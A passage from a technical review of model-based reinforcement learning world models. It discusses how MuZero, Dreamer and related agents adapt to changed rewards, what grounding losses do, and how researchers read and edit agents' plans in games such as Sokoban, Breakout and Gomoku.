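Freezing the learned model hurt DreamerV3 badly and DIAMOND somewhat, but Simulus did better with a frozen model. Freezing earlier was predicted to do more harm, but it did so only in STORM. In DIAMOND, freezing later did more harm. Constant updating can therefore explain only part of the gap.

Comparing these results with the earlier experiment supports the local view more strongly than this table does alone. STORM's agent still scored 20.0 after a long period of continued training with a frozen model, whereas a new policy trained in STORM's frozen model scored −21.0. The corresponding scores for Simulus were 18.9 and −11.6. These models seem able to maintain a policy that already plays well but not to train one from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because the continuing agents could also use new real games.

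Models can support new policies much better when their training data is broader. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let Dreamer-type agents explore without pursuing a task, for example by seeking out transitions that their models predicted badly. A separate policy learned the task in imagination and did not influence what data the agent collected. On 25 simulated control tasks, with body measurements as input and a million steps of exploration, many of the exploration methods matched agents trained directly on the task. But in Craftax, a Minecraft-like game where the agent must gather materials and craft tools in the right order, the best method reached only 51% of the directly trained agent's score after five million steps.

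More practice in imagination didn't close that gap. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 policy updates inside models of Craftax. Before any task-directed play, the policy scored no better after 500,000 updates than after 50,000, and policies with more practice in imagination gained less from real play afterwards. They suggest that the policy becomes committed to the familiar parts of the game that the model represents well. These agents had at least ten times as much real experience as those in the Atari100K tests, so exploration may not be the only reason their models were more useful.

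### When the reward or the goal changes

An accurate model of an environment should let an agent adapt quickly when the reward changes but the dynamics don't. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car with two places to finish. Reaching the hilltop earned 4 points and stopping at the bottom of the valley earned 2. After training, the researchers cut the hilltop reward to 1 and let the agent practise only near the hilltop. An ideal planner would now head for the valley from almost anywhere.

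The experiment measured how much further training across the whole environment each agent needed, weighting each step by how often the agent still failed to reach the valley. An ideal planner scores 0. Sarsa(λ), a standard method without a model, scored 7,300, and MuZero scored 2,240 with its best settings. MuZero had therefore transferred part of what it learned but was well short of ideal.

MuZero's dynamics function may still have been right. The finishing places were 80 to 120 steps away, and a search with 50 simulations can't look more than 50 steps ahead, so the agent had to rely on its value network. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) notes that MuZero updates values only for states it has visited, so practice near the hilltop does little to correct values elsewhere.

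Wan and colleagues found that DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet also failed to adapt when a reward was reduced in a version of Reacher with two targets. When DreamerV2 kept all its old experience, its model continued to overestimate the reduced reward. When they deleted the old experience at the time of the change, the model learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting old experience only from the area that has changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) confirms the failure in ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents and proposes dividing the environment among several models. These failures involve predicted rewards and continued training, so they are weak evidence about the models' dynamics.

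*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests the dynamics more directly, with models trained on recorded demonstrations. In the demonstrations of the block-pushing task PushT, the pusher always moves towards the block when it is far away. A model can predict these recordings well by learning that the pusher approaches the block, without learning what each action does. Nam and colleagues then set a new goal that requires the pusher to avoid the block. Every position and action is familiar from training, but many combinations of them are rare.

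They built eight such variants of four tasks and tested five image-based models, including LeWM, and predictors given the true state. With the true state, planning worked as well as before or better when the new goal required only free movement. It got worse in every variant that required contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew 10 to 1,000 times larger. The image-based models' performance generally fell more, so unfamiliar combinations cause problems for the encoder as well as the dynamics function.

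Nam and colleagues also held the state fixed, changed the action and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in situations where the demonstrators had nearly always taken the same action. A small change isn't always an error, because some actions have little effect, but this is the pattern to expect if a model has partly learned the demonstrators' habits.

### Search that tracks the model's uncertainty

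MuZero's search has no direct way to distinguish a prediction based on plenty of experience from a guess. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add one. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from having too little data, as opposed to randomness in the environment. Their method estimates it from how unfamiliar a situation is, for example by counting visits, and attaches a variance to each predicted reward and value. As the search passes a return up the tree, it passes up the variance as well:

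$$\mathrm{Var}[G^k]=\sum_{j=0}^{l-k-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat r^{\,k+1+j}]+\gamma^{2(l-k)}\,\mathrm{Var}[v^l]$$

Suppose a path has two predicted rewards, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, followed by a leaf value with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, the variance at the top is 0.01 + 0.008 + 0.164 = 0.182, so the standard deviation is about 0.43. The formula assumes the errors are independent. If they might not be, adding the discounted standard deviations gives an upper limit of about 0.60.

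For each action, the search averages the standard deviations of all the returns it has computed. Call this average σ. More visits don't automatically shrink σ, since the returns may share the same mistakes. The search then replaces the mean value Q in its selection formula with

$$Q(z,a)+\beta\,\sigma(z,a)$$

A positive β sends the agent towards uncertain actions, where it can learn something new, while a negative β would make it avoid them. Unlike the policy prior, this could distinguish actions that the agent seldom takes from actions whose results the model can't predict.

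Oren and colleagues tested only positive values. In one experiment, agents wrote short programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and earned a reward only for a correct program. AlphaZero with epistemic search solved the harder of two tasks in far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. That experiment used the environment's true rules, so the uncertainty was about values, not dynamics.

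One test of MuZero used Deep Sea, a grid in which only one long sequence of moves leads to the main reward and every correct move carries a small penalty. Ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero practically can't solve it. MuZero with epistemic search, which passes uncertainty estimates through the search tree, learned significantly faster than a version that made the estimates but didn't pass them through the tree. The slower version solved the 40 by 40 grid in only two of five runs and never solved the 50 by 50 grid.

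Using a negative β to make plans safer is still only a proposal. It would also need a way to account for predicted states becoming less certain with every step, which the Deep Sea version of MuZero lacked. Without that, the search would underestimate risk most in the deepest parts of the tree.

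## Training losses that tie latent dynamics to real observations

De Vries and colleagues found that MuZero's unrolled and encoded states lay in different regions of latent space. They then tried adding a *grounding loss*, a training term that ties latent states or their predictions to real observations. Researchers have since tested many such losses. Decoding losses make latent states easier to inspect, but their effect on play is mixed. Losses that compare latent states with each other improve play more often, especially when the agent has little data or faces unfamiliar levels. If these losses cover many steps, they can also make long forecasts much more accurate.

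### Matching latent states or decoding them

The more direct loss compares each unrolled state with the encoded state of the same moment:

$$L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert z_{t+k}^0-z_t^k\rVert^2$$

The alternative is to train a decoder d to turn each unrolled state into the observation that really followed:

$$L_{\text{decode}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert o_{t+k}-d(z_t^k)\rVert^2$$

Either loss is multiplied by a weight and added to MuZero's usual loss. The matching loss only requires unrolled states to contain what the encoder keeps, so they can match the encoder's states perfectly and still lack information about the ball in Breakout. The decoding loss requires information about the screen itself, but unrolled states can still occupy a different region of latent space from the encoder's states, because the decoder can learn to reconstruct screens from both regions. This separation makes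 probe results and latent rollout consistency (LRC) harder to interpret.

### How the matching loss can collapse

Like LeWM's prediction loss, the matching loss falls to zero if the encoder maps every screen to the same vector and the dynamics function returns that vector. MuZero's reward and value losses discourage complete collapse, which would leave the agent unable to tell good positions from bad ones. But the encoder could still drop details that are hard to predict and don't affect the score. A constant vector can't minimize the decoding loss, because it can't reproduce different screens.

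De Vries and colleagues blocked the learning signal through the later encoded states, so training moves the dynamics function's output towards the encoder's, but not the reverse. This removes the direct pressure on the encoder to give every observation the same output. An encoder that did so would still bring this loss to zero, so the method relies on MuZero's other losses to train a useful encoder.

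*SimSiam*, a method for learning from unlabelled images, adds two small networks, a projector φ and a predictor ψ. Applied to MuZero, it gives the loss

$$L_{\text{SimSiam}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\Big(\psi\big(\phi(z_t^k)\big),\;\mathrm{sg}\big[\phi(z_{t+k}^0)\big]\Big)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity and sg again blocks learning. In practice, the blocked signal and the one-sided predictor together prevent collapse. But this loss compares the states only after the extra networks have transformed them, so the latent states themselves can still differ.

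LeWM's Gaussian regulariser, SIGReg, projects the latent states onto various directions and penalises projections that don't follow a bell curve. It therefore strongly penalises a constant encoder, which puts every state at a single point. *Contrastive* losses instead train the predicted state to be closer to the correct encoded state than to encoded states from other moments, which is impossible if all the encoded states are the same.

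### Small control tasks and Atari

De Vries and colleagues tested both losses on CartPole and MountainCar. On CartPole, ordinary MuZero learned to get the maximum score consistently in about 75% of runs, and neither loss reliably raised that figure. On MountainCar, both losses sped up learning, the matching loss more so, although every version eventually played equally well. The researchers suggest that grounding helps most when rewards are rare. CartPole gives a reward at every step, while in MountainCar the agent learns nothing from its score until the car reaches the hilltop. Their explanation is plausible, but two tasks are too few to establish it. The MountainCar decoder also had to reproduce only two numbers, position and velocity, so its success may not carry over to images.

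The best-known evidence comes from EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that Ye and colleagues designed in 2021 to learn from little data. It adds a SimSiam consistency loss and makes several other changes, which together raised MuZero's mean score on Atari 100k from 56.2% to 194.3% of human performance. When Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, performance fell most without the consistency loss. The loss was therefore important to the full agent, but the experiment didn't measure how much it would help MuZero without the other changes.

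*The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested adding either the SimSiam loss or a decoding loss to an otherwise unchanged MuZero agent, using EfficientZero's weight of 2 and about the same amount of play. It trained each version ten times on Pong and five times on Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

| Game | SimSiam loss | Decoding loss |
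|---|---|---|
| Pong | Better than MuZero | About the same |
| Breakout | Better than MuZero | Worse |
| Ms. Pacman | Worse than MuZero | Worse |

The Breakout comparison is uncertain because one ordinary MuZero run scored far above the others. Popovici suggests that Ms. Pacman is too complex for the extra losses to help with so little data. Even in Pong, the decoder's pictures of the ball and paddles had visible flaws at the end of training.

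The loss weight had a large and irregular effect. In Pong, the SimSiam agent did best at weights of 2 and 8 and worse in between. Raising the weight to 8 hurt it in Breakout and helped it in Ms. Pacman, though not enough to match ordinary MuZero. Other implementation details mattered at least as much. Popovici's ordinary MuZero averaged 7.4 in Pong, while the supposedly equivalent agent that Ye and colleagues used as their baseline averaged −6.7. A gap this large makes comparisons between papers a poor way to judge a loss.

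### New levels and new tasks

Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each Procgen game and tested it on new levels. Besides the decoding loss, they tried a contrastive loss and a self-predictive one, in which the dynamics function predicts the latent states that a separate target network computes from later screens.

| Agent | Mean score on new levels (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.50 |
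| With decoding loss | 0.57 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| With self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The two losses that work in latent space gave about twice the improvement of the decoding loss. With the contrastive loss, MuZero needed only a third of the data to match the ordinary agent's final score. The extra losses barely helped with 10 training levels but helped considerably with 100 or more. Among agents with equal training scores, those with an extra loss generally did better on new levels, so the benefit isn't limited to better performance on the training levels.

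Grounding losses may help partly by improving the encoder, not just planning. Anand and colleagues also trained a similar model-free agent, which scored 0.36. Training it to predict rewards and values five steps ahead raised its score to 0.45, even though it never planned with those predictions. Learning to predict can therefore improve the encoder.

The benefits mostly disappeared when the task changed. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and tested them on others. Without further training, MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time after 10 training tasks and 17.7% after 45, compared with 25.0% and 18.5% with the decoding loss. After practising the new tasks, agents with the decoding loss finished slightly ahead (97.5% against 94.1% for 10 training tasks, and 81.7% against 76.7% for 45), but they did no better across the practice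 period as a whole.

Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The training data come from behaviour suited to the old tasks, so the model may be inaccurate in states that a new task requires the agent to visit. MuZero's usual losses may also make the latent states overemphasise features that mattered for the old tasks. Even an agent with perfect dynamics still has to learn what the new task rewards. A grounding loss alone can't fix the first or third problem.

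### Clearer pictures of Breakout

Guei and colleagues varied both losses to see how they affected the decoded pictures and the agents' play. The Go figures are Elo ratings against an agent trained with neither loss, whose rating is fixed at 1,000. The Breakout figures are average points.

| Game | Decoder weight | Without consistency loss | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.1 | 1,131 | 965 |
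| Go | 0.5 | 919 | 1,035 |
| Go | 1 | 1,089 | 977 |
| Go | 2 | 947 | 1,040 |
| Breakout | 1 | 351 | 384 |
| Breakout | 15 | 351 | 382 |
| Breakout | 25 | 331 | 359 |
| Breakout | 35 | 367 | 359 |

Guei and colleagues see no clear trend. In Go, the consistency loss helped at two decoder weights and hurt at the other two. The ratings also rose and fell irregularly as the decoder weight increased, as they would if chance differences between training runs were larger than any effect of the losses. In Breakout, the consistency loss may have helped, since agents trained with it scored higher at three of the four weights. But the average gain was only about 6%, which is too small to be convincing with one result per setting.

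The pictures changed much more. In Breakout, the consistency loss and decoder weights of 25 or more each made them markedly clearer. At weights of 15 or less, the pictures were mostly wrong, although those agents played as well as the others. Very high weights sometimes destabilised training, which made both play and pictures worse. In Go, the boards were clear at every setting, apart from a few misplaced stones at the two lowest decoder weights, and the consistency loss made almost no difference.

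So someone who wants to inspect a MuZero agent on Atari has good reason to train it with both losses, although the losses also change the agent being inspected.

### More weight on the ball

An ordinary image loss barely penalises a model for omitting a small object, because a 4-pixel ball makes up only 0.1% of a 64 by 64 image.

Lu and colleagues, whose frozen Atari models had proved poor places to train a new Pong policy, added a second reconstruction loss for the ball alone:

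$$L_{\text{ball}}=\frac{\sum_p b_p\,(x_p-\hat x_p)^2}{\max\big(1,\sum_p b_p\big)}$$

Here $x_p$ and $\hat x_p$ are the real and predicted values of pixel p, and $b_p$ is 1 if the pixel belongs to the ball and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of ball pixels makes the loss independent of the ball's size. An image-segmentation program, SAM2, located the ball in the training images.

They trained three models of each type with the ball loss and three without it, all on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong. They then froze each model and trained a new policy on images the model generated. The table shows the policies' average scores in the real game, where scores can range from −21 to 21.

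| Model | Ordinary loss | With ball loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 5.8 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | 8.6 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | 12.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 11.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0 |

The gains in four of the five models suggest that losing the ball was part of the problem. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the ball loss term and kept the one that scored highest on this same test. Results also varied widely between training runs, especially for TWISTER.

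Every policy still lost to its opponent on average, so drawing the ball clearly isn't enough. For example, a better picture of the ball can't correct STORM's unresponsive paddle. In Simulus, the loss affected only the network that compresses images into tokens, not the one that predicts how the tokens change. Its generated games looked no better, but the policies improved. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters and to be able to mark it in an image, so it would be harder to apply to a rule such as how the ball bounces.

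### Dreamer without a decoder

Another response is to remove the decoder. Dreamer trains its prior to match its posterior, but *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports that this alone doesn't produce a good model without reconstruction. To make the latent state informative, *Dreamer-CDP* trains the model to predict a continuous encoding of each observation instead of reconstructing the observation itself.

R2-Dreamer keeps the rest of DreamerV3 and replaces the reconstruction loss with one that compares the latent state and the encoder's output for the current image (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*). A linear map first converts the latent state to the same number of features as that output. The loss is then

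$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of data, between feature i of the converted latent state and feature j of the encoder's output. The first term rewards each feature for tracking its counterpart. The second discourages different features from duplicating each other. A constant has no correlation with anything, so collapse is costly. Because correlations ignore scale, a feature that tracks a tiny target counts as much as one that tracks the background, provided the encoder has such a feature.

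Morihira and colleagues found R2-Dreamer competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and it trained 1.59 times as fast as their own version of DreamerV3. R2-Dreamer substantially outperformed both DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on five tasks in which they had shrunk the important objects, such as a target for an arm to reach, which was a third of its usual size, and a ball, which was a twelfth. When the researchers covered parts of the image to see which ones affected the policy, R2-Dreamer's policy depended mainly on the small target, while the other agents' policies depended on more scattered areas.

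*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains a Dreamer-style agent, NE-Dreamer, to predict the encoder's output for the next image. On navigation tasks that require memory, NE-Dreamer did better than the agents it was compared with, and it did about as well as them on standard control tasks.

These results seem to conflict with those of Keller and colleagues, who compared DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer after a period of exploration without a task. New policies generally performed best with DreamerV3, although R2-Dreamer transferred well between walking tasks when given body measurements instead of images. The versions differed in more than their main loss, so Keller and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a clean test of reconstruction.

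The difference is likely due to whether task reward influenced the latent states. In Morihira and colleagues' experiments, reward helped shape those states and could train the encoder to preserve information about a tiny target. In Keller and colleagues' exploration phase, task reward had no influence on the world model. The NoisyShape experiment of Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues fits this explanation, because its reward was pure noise and R2-Dreamer retained less about the shapes than DreamerV3 did.

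Reconstruction losses waste capacity on backgrounds and can still miss a small object, but what they preserve doesn't depend on a particular reward. Training on rewards and values can preserve a ball that is too small for a decoder to reproduce, but it doesn't train the agent to remember a lamp that only a later task will reward. Matching losses don't settle the choice, because they make predictions agree with the encoder without determining what the encoder keeps.

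### Matching over many steps

TD-MPC2 and LeWM both have a matching term, and their forecasts from images still drifted badly over longer horizons in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests. *world2vec*, a reward-free model from October 2026, makes two changes to LeWM's approach. Its dynamics function $\hat f$ predicts how fast the latent state is changing instead of the next latent state,

$$z_t^{k+1}=z_t^k+\Delta t\,\hat f(z_t^k,a_{t+k})$$

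and its matching loss covers 10 to 40 unrolled steps. With a one-step loss, the model always starts from an encoded state in training. With a longer one, it has to make predictions from its own slightly wrong outputs, and training penalises the errors that build up.

The table compares models trained from images. It gives LRC one second ahead, averaged over Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole, and the reward in each task out of 1,000. The one-step versions are small models like *world2vec* but without its two changes.

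| Model | LRC | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| One-step, SIGReg | 37.4% | 12 | 87 | 201 |
| One-step, contrastive | 51.2% | 3 | 104 | 154 |
| *world2vec*, SIGReg | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| *world2vec*, contrastive | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

On Pendulum and Reacher, accuracy and planning improved together. These results are better evidence than the Atari ones that grounding can help a planner, because *world2vec* plans towards an encoded goal, as LeWM does, and has no value network to make up for bad forecasts.

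Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from computing the loss over more steps. In the SIGReg version, going from 1 step to 20 raised LRC from 59.3% to 90.2% on Pendulum, from 61.5% to 98.7% on Reacher and from 0% to 86.4% on CartPole. Predicting the change in latent state also helped, but models that predicted the next latent state directly could still reach an average LRC of 90% or more with the longer loss and a suitable latent size.

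This kind of accuracy wasn't enough for planning from images in CartPole. In the SIGReg version, extending the loss from one step to 40 made the latent states far more predictable, but a probe's R² for the true state stayed at about 38%. Planning also failed in the contrastive version, where the probe's R² reached about 80%. Both versions could control CartPole when they received scrambled position measurements instead of images, so the method can handle the task in principle.

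Stronger multi-step matching doesn't always lead to better plans. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) trained models with a matching loss over horizons from 1 to 20 steps and varied its weight. On videos of drifting digits, raising the weight from 0 to 0.8 halved the error 20 steps ahead. They also planned with the trained models on a version of Pendulum that gives only penalties, so a return closer to zero is better.

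| Weight of multi-step loss | Mean return on Pendulum |
|---|---|
| 0 | −713 |
| 0.8 | −756 |
| 1.2 | −768 |

The differences don't show that the loss did harm, because there were only three training runs per weight and the returns at a weight of 0 had a standard deviation of 62 across runs. But there is no sign of a benefit either, even though the loss changed the dynamics in the intended direction. Without the loss, the gap between two latent states grew by a factor of up to 2.51 over 20 steps for 95% of the pairs tested, or about 4.7% per step. With a weight of 0.8, it grew by a factor of up to 1.74 for the same percentage of pairs, or about 2.8% per step.

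The models in this experiment received Pendulum's true state, and their error 20 steps ahead was tiny even without the extra loss. In the *world2vec* comparison, the models worked from images and the one-step versions predicted poorly, which left much more room for improvement. Bhand and Joshi's planner also tried only 32 random action sequences at a time, which may have limited its returns more than prediction errors did.

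## Reading an agent's plans from search trees and imagined rollouts

The losses that make MuZero's latent states easier to decode also let researchers see which futures its search considered before a move. The decoded plan can be wrong about the environment, if the model predicts things that wouldn't happen, or about the agent, if it chose its action for reasons the plan doesn't show. These errors need separate tests, because a plan that forecasts the environment badly may still correctly explain why the agent acted.

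### What MuZero and Dreamer leave to read

MuZero's search tree stores visit counts and average values for the actions it tried. Each node also has a latent state, which a decoder can turn into a picture. The simplest way to read a plan is to start at the root and keep following the most visited action. MuZero searches again after every real move, so it may abandon this plan at any point.

The later steps of the line also rest on less evidence. If 60% of the visits at each node go to the most-visited action, a search with 50 simulations visits the first move of the line about 30 times and the fifth about 4 times. With so few visits, the fifth move mostly reflects the policy prior.

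Raw visit counts and values are hard for most users to interpret. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a system in which a language model answers questions about a search by citing these statistics. If the search tree doesn't contain enough evidence for an answer, the system expands it. The new branches can help a user judge whether a move was good, but they can't explain why the agent chose it, because they were added after the choice was made.

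Dreamer doesn't search when it acts, so it produces no search tree. Its decoded imagined trajectories show the kind of experience that shaped the policy in training, not a plan that the agent consults. For example, *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) presents decoded 50-step "dreams" from a DreamerV2 agent. Such dreams only approximate what the policy learned from, because Dreamer's model keeps changing during training. To see the actual training rollouts, researchers would have to save them as the agent generates them.

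### A decoded Gomoku search

Guei and colleagues decoded part of a search tree from their Gomoku (five-in-a-row) agent.

| Node | What it represents | Decoded board |
|---|---|---|
| R | The current position | Clear |
| A, B, D, E | Legal continuations | Clear |
| C | A stone placed on an occupied point | Blurred |
| F | White completes five in a row after Black has already won | Blurred |
| G, H, I | Further moves after the game has ended | Blurred |

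The search tree contains impossible positions because MuZero checks the rules only at the root. Positions past the end of the game make up a larger share of the tree when the game is within about five moves of ending and when the search is larger.

White's move at node F didn't affect the predicted value, though a search that no longer represented Black's win might have treated White's five stones as a comeback. Nodes G, H and I all had higher values for Black than node E, so the model still predicted Black's win with confidence as the search continued.

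To check this more widely, Guei and colleagues ran the dynamics function through 500 complete games and for 100 steps past the end of each. The predicted values still matched the real result for about the first ten of those extra steps. They conclude that the unrolled states retain information about the outcome, which explains why these impossible branches don't ruin MuZero's play.

The blur correctly marks positions that can't occur, but it is weak evidence about whether their values are usable. As in long rollouts, some of the blur may come from the decoder, which never learned to draw a stone on an occupied point. The pictures also all come from a single search tree, in a game whose boards are easy to decode.

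### Thinker learns how to search

MuZero's designers wrote its search rule by hand, whereas the agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns its own. Before each real action, this agent, also called Thinker, takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model. At each step, it chooses an action to try and whether to return to the current real position afterwards. After five steps in a row, it must return.

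The agent receives a summary of what it has tried so far, including visit counts and the average and best returns found after each action. It then chooses a real action. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so the agent learns to make them only because they lead to better real actions. After 50 million frames of training on Sokoban, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model.

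People can watch Thinker's rollouts because its model predicts images. One network predicts the next frame, the reward and whether the episode will end. A second network takes the predicted frames as input and estimates values and action probabilities. To train the first network, Chung and colleagues compare predicted and real frames after the second network's encoder φ has processed them:

$$L_{\text{feature}}=\lVert\phi(\hat o_{t+k})-\phi(o_{t+k})\rVert^2$$

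The feature loss gives more weight to details that matter for values and actions. In Breakout, a model trained on ordinary pixel error produced good frames but left out the ball, while a model trained with the feature loss usually learned to draw the ball early in training.

A clear frame still doesn't prove that the agent used what it shows. The second network also receives the real starting frame and the sequence of actions, so it can learn to ignore the predicted frames. The agent receives the summary and the networks' internal states, not the frames.

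A rollout also may not show what the agent intends to do. In one Sokoban example, Thinker imagined four ways of pushing the boxes and then followed the third for five moves. In Breakout, it sometimes missed the ball in imagination and then hit it in the real game, perhaps because the rollout had shown it what to avoid. An observer who read those rollouts as plans would have wrongly predicted a miss.

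The best predictor of an agent's choice differs between designs. MuZero chooses according to visit counts, whereas Thinker's real actions were most closely related to the best return found after each action. When Chung and colleagues applied a MuZero-style rule to the same searches, the rule picked the most visited action over 80% of the time, but only about half of those actions also had the highest return.

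More recent agents also plan with images. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), the agent alternates between proposing an action and predicting the resulting image, which it uses to choose the next action. It can also revisit earlier plans and compare several imagined futures before it acts.

### Predicting the next five actions

If a decoded plan reflects what an agent is about to do, it should help an observer predict the agent's behaviour. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this on four Sokoban agents. MuZero and Thinker plan with a learned model. DRC has no such model, but it repeats its internal computation several times before each action and behaves as if it plans. IMPALA is a standard agent with neither a learned model nor repeated computation.

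A separate network, the predictor, was trained to forecast an agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. The predictor also had to forecast whether the agent would stand on a certain empty square within five steps. This square was chosen at random and painted blue, which had no effect on the game.

The predictor always received the current position and action. In some tests it also received part of the agent's internal computation: the most visited line of MuZero's search, all of Thinker's rollouts, or the activations of DRC or IMPALA. With 50,000 training examples, adding MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of predicting all five actions correctly from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, this would be a rise from about 83% to 97% per action. Thinker's rollouts helped by a similar amount. Activations from DRC and IMPALA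 moderately improved predictions of actions but did not improve predictions about the blue square.

MuZero's plan is therefore a good predictor of its next actions, at least in Sokoban. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the plan helped, because the predictor received the planned actions together with the predicted frames. It also doesn't show that the search caused the actions. The policy prior steers the search, so the most visited line could predict MuZero's behaviour even if searching never changed a move. A useful control would be to run the policy prior alone inside the model and see how well that predicts the next five actions. Chung and colleagues did not run such simulations for MuZero or Thinker.

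The DRC and IMPALA policies each played five steps in a learned model, and the predictor received the resulting rollouts. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the learned model was nearly perfect. The method would suit Dreamer well, since its actor already works on latent states and needs no decoded images.

Chung and colleagues then made the models inaccurate in three ways.

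| Change | Typical error in the model's frames |
|---|---|
| A much smaller model | A box goes through a wall; the blue square disappears |
| The game ignores 25% of actions | The character gradually fades |
| The screen shows the character up to one step from its true place | The character disappears |

Predictions of actions generally degraded less when they came from MuZero's and Thinker's plans than from simulated play, probably because a planner with a bad model still tends to follow its plan. A simulated agent has to react to strange frames it never saw in training, so it may behave differently from the real one. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust, because a plan can't help much if the model misplaces the character or the square.

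The blue square also shows that a picture can contain more than the agent needs. Chung and colleagues added a loss on the raw image to make their models draw the square, although it never affected the reward. Someone watching the rollouts would see the square in the right place and might wrongly assume that it mattered to the agent. This loss and the image-predicting network also make their MuZero different from DeepMind's, whose plans would be harder to read.

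### Editing a plan to see whether the agent follows it

DRC's activations helped the predictor only moderately. This could be because they contain a plan, or just because they describe the current position in a convenient form. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by editing the activations.

They first trained linear probes to decode, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes. They became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as expected if the agent was still planning.

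Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to make it plan the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by taking the long route. As a control, they added directions of similar size from untrained probes.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Untrained probe |
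|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Meaningless control edits also often produced the long route, but edits made with the trained probes worked much better, so the agent does seem to use the plan the probes decode.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a DRC agent's plan could be read without probes. Of the 96 channels in its hidden state, 59 represent future movements, most for a single direction. Erasing the memory of those 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the 59, which still caused a 41.3% drop.

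Their edits also show that a plan can be easy to read but hard to use for changing the agent's behaviour. Changing the channels for box movements produced the intended action 86.3% of the time, and probes did nearly as well, at 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the channels scored 53.2% and the probes only 20.7%. The channels scored lower here because the agent uses them only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

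An equivalent test in Gomoku would edit one latent state in MuZero's tree so that it decodes to a board without a threatening row of stones, then continue the search from the edited state. If MuZero had been about to block that row, it should now play elsewhere, and a random edit of the same size shouldn't have that effect. Nobody seems to have published this test for MuZero.

If the move didn't change, the edit may have faded before it reached the states that decide the search. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao and colleagues measured how long edits last in DreamerV3 and two other world models. In one test, on the platform game CoinRun, they replaced part of STORM's internal state with the version computed from the real screen, which raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, the accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. These experiments tested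 predictions rather than decisions, but they suggest that researchers should check whether an edit lasts before concluding that an agent ignores what they changed.

### Checking what the model thinks an action will do

People usually read a rollout as a prediction of what the agent's actions will cause. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) proposes testing such predictions in three stages. The first checks that a probe can read the relevant variable from real encoded states. The second changes an action in the real environment and checks that the probe can detect the effect. Only if both succeed does the third stage compare the model's imagined effect with the real one.

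Vakalis applied the test to three LeWM models of a running cheetah, with torso speed as the variable and a horizon of five steps. Probes read the current speed fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6. For the effect of changing an action, the R² was between 0.13 and 0.20 when the probe read the real outcome. When it read the imagined outcome, the R² was between −6.3 and −3.4, which is far worse than predicting that the change would have no effect.

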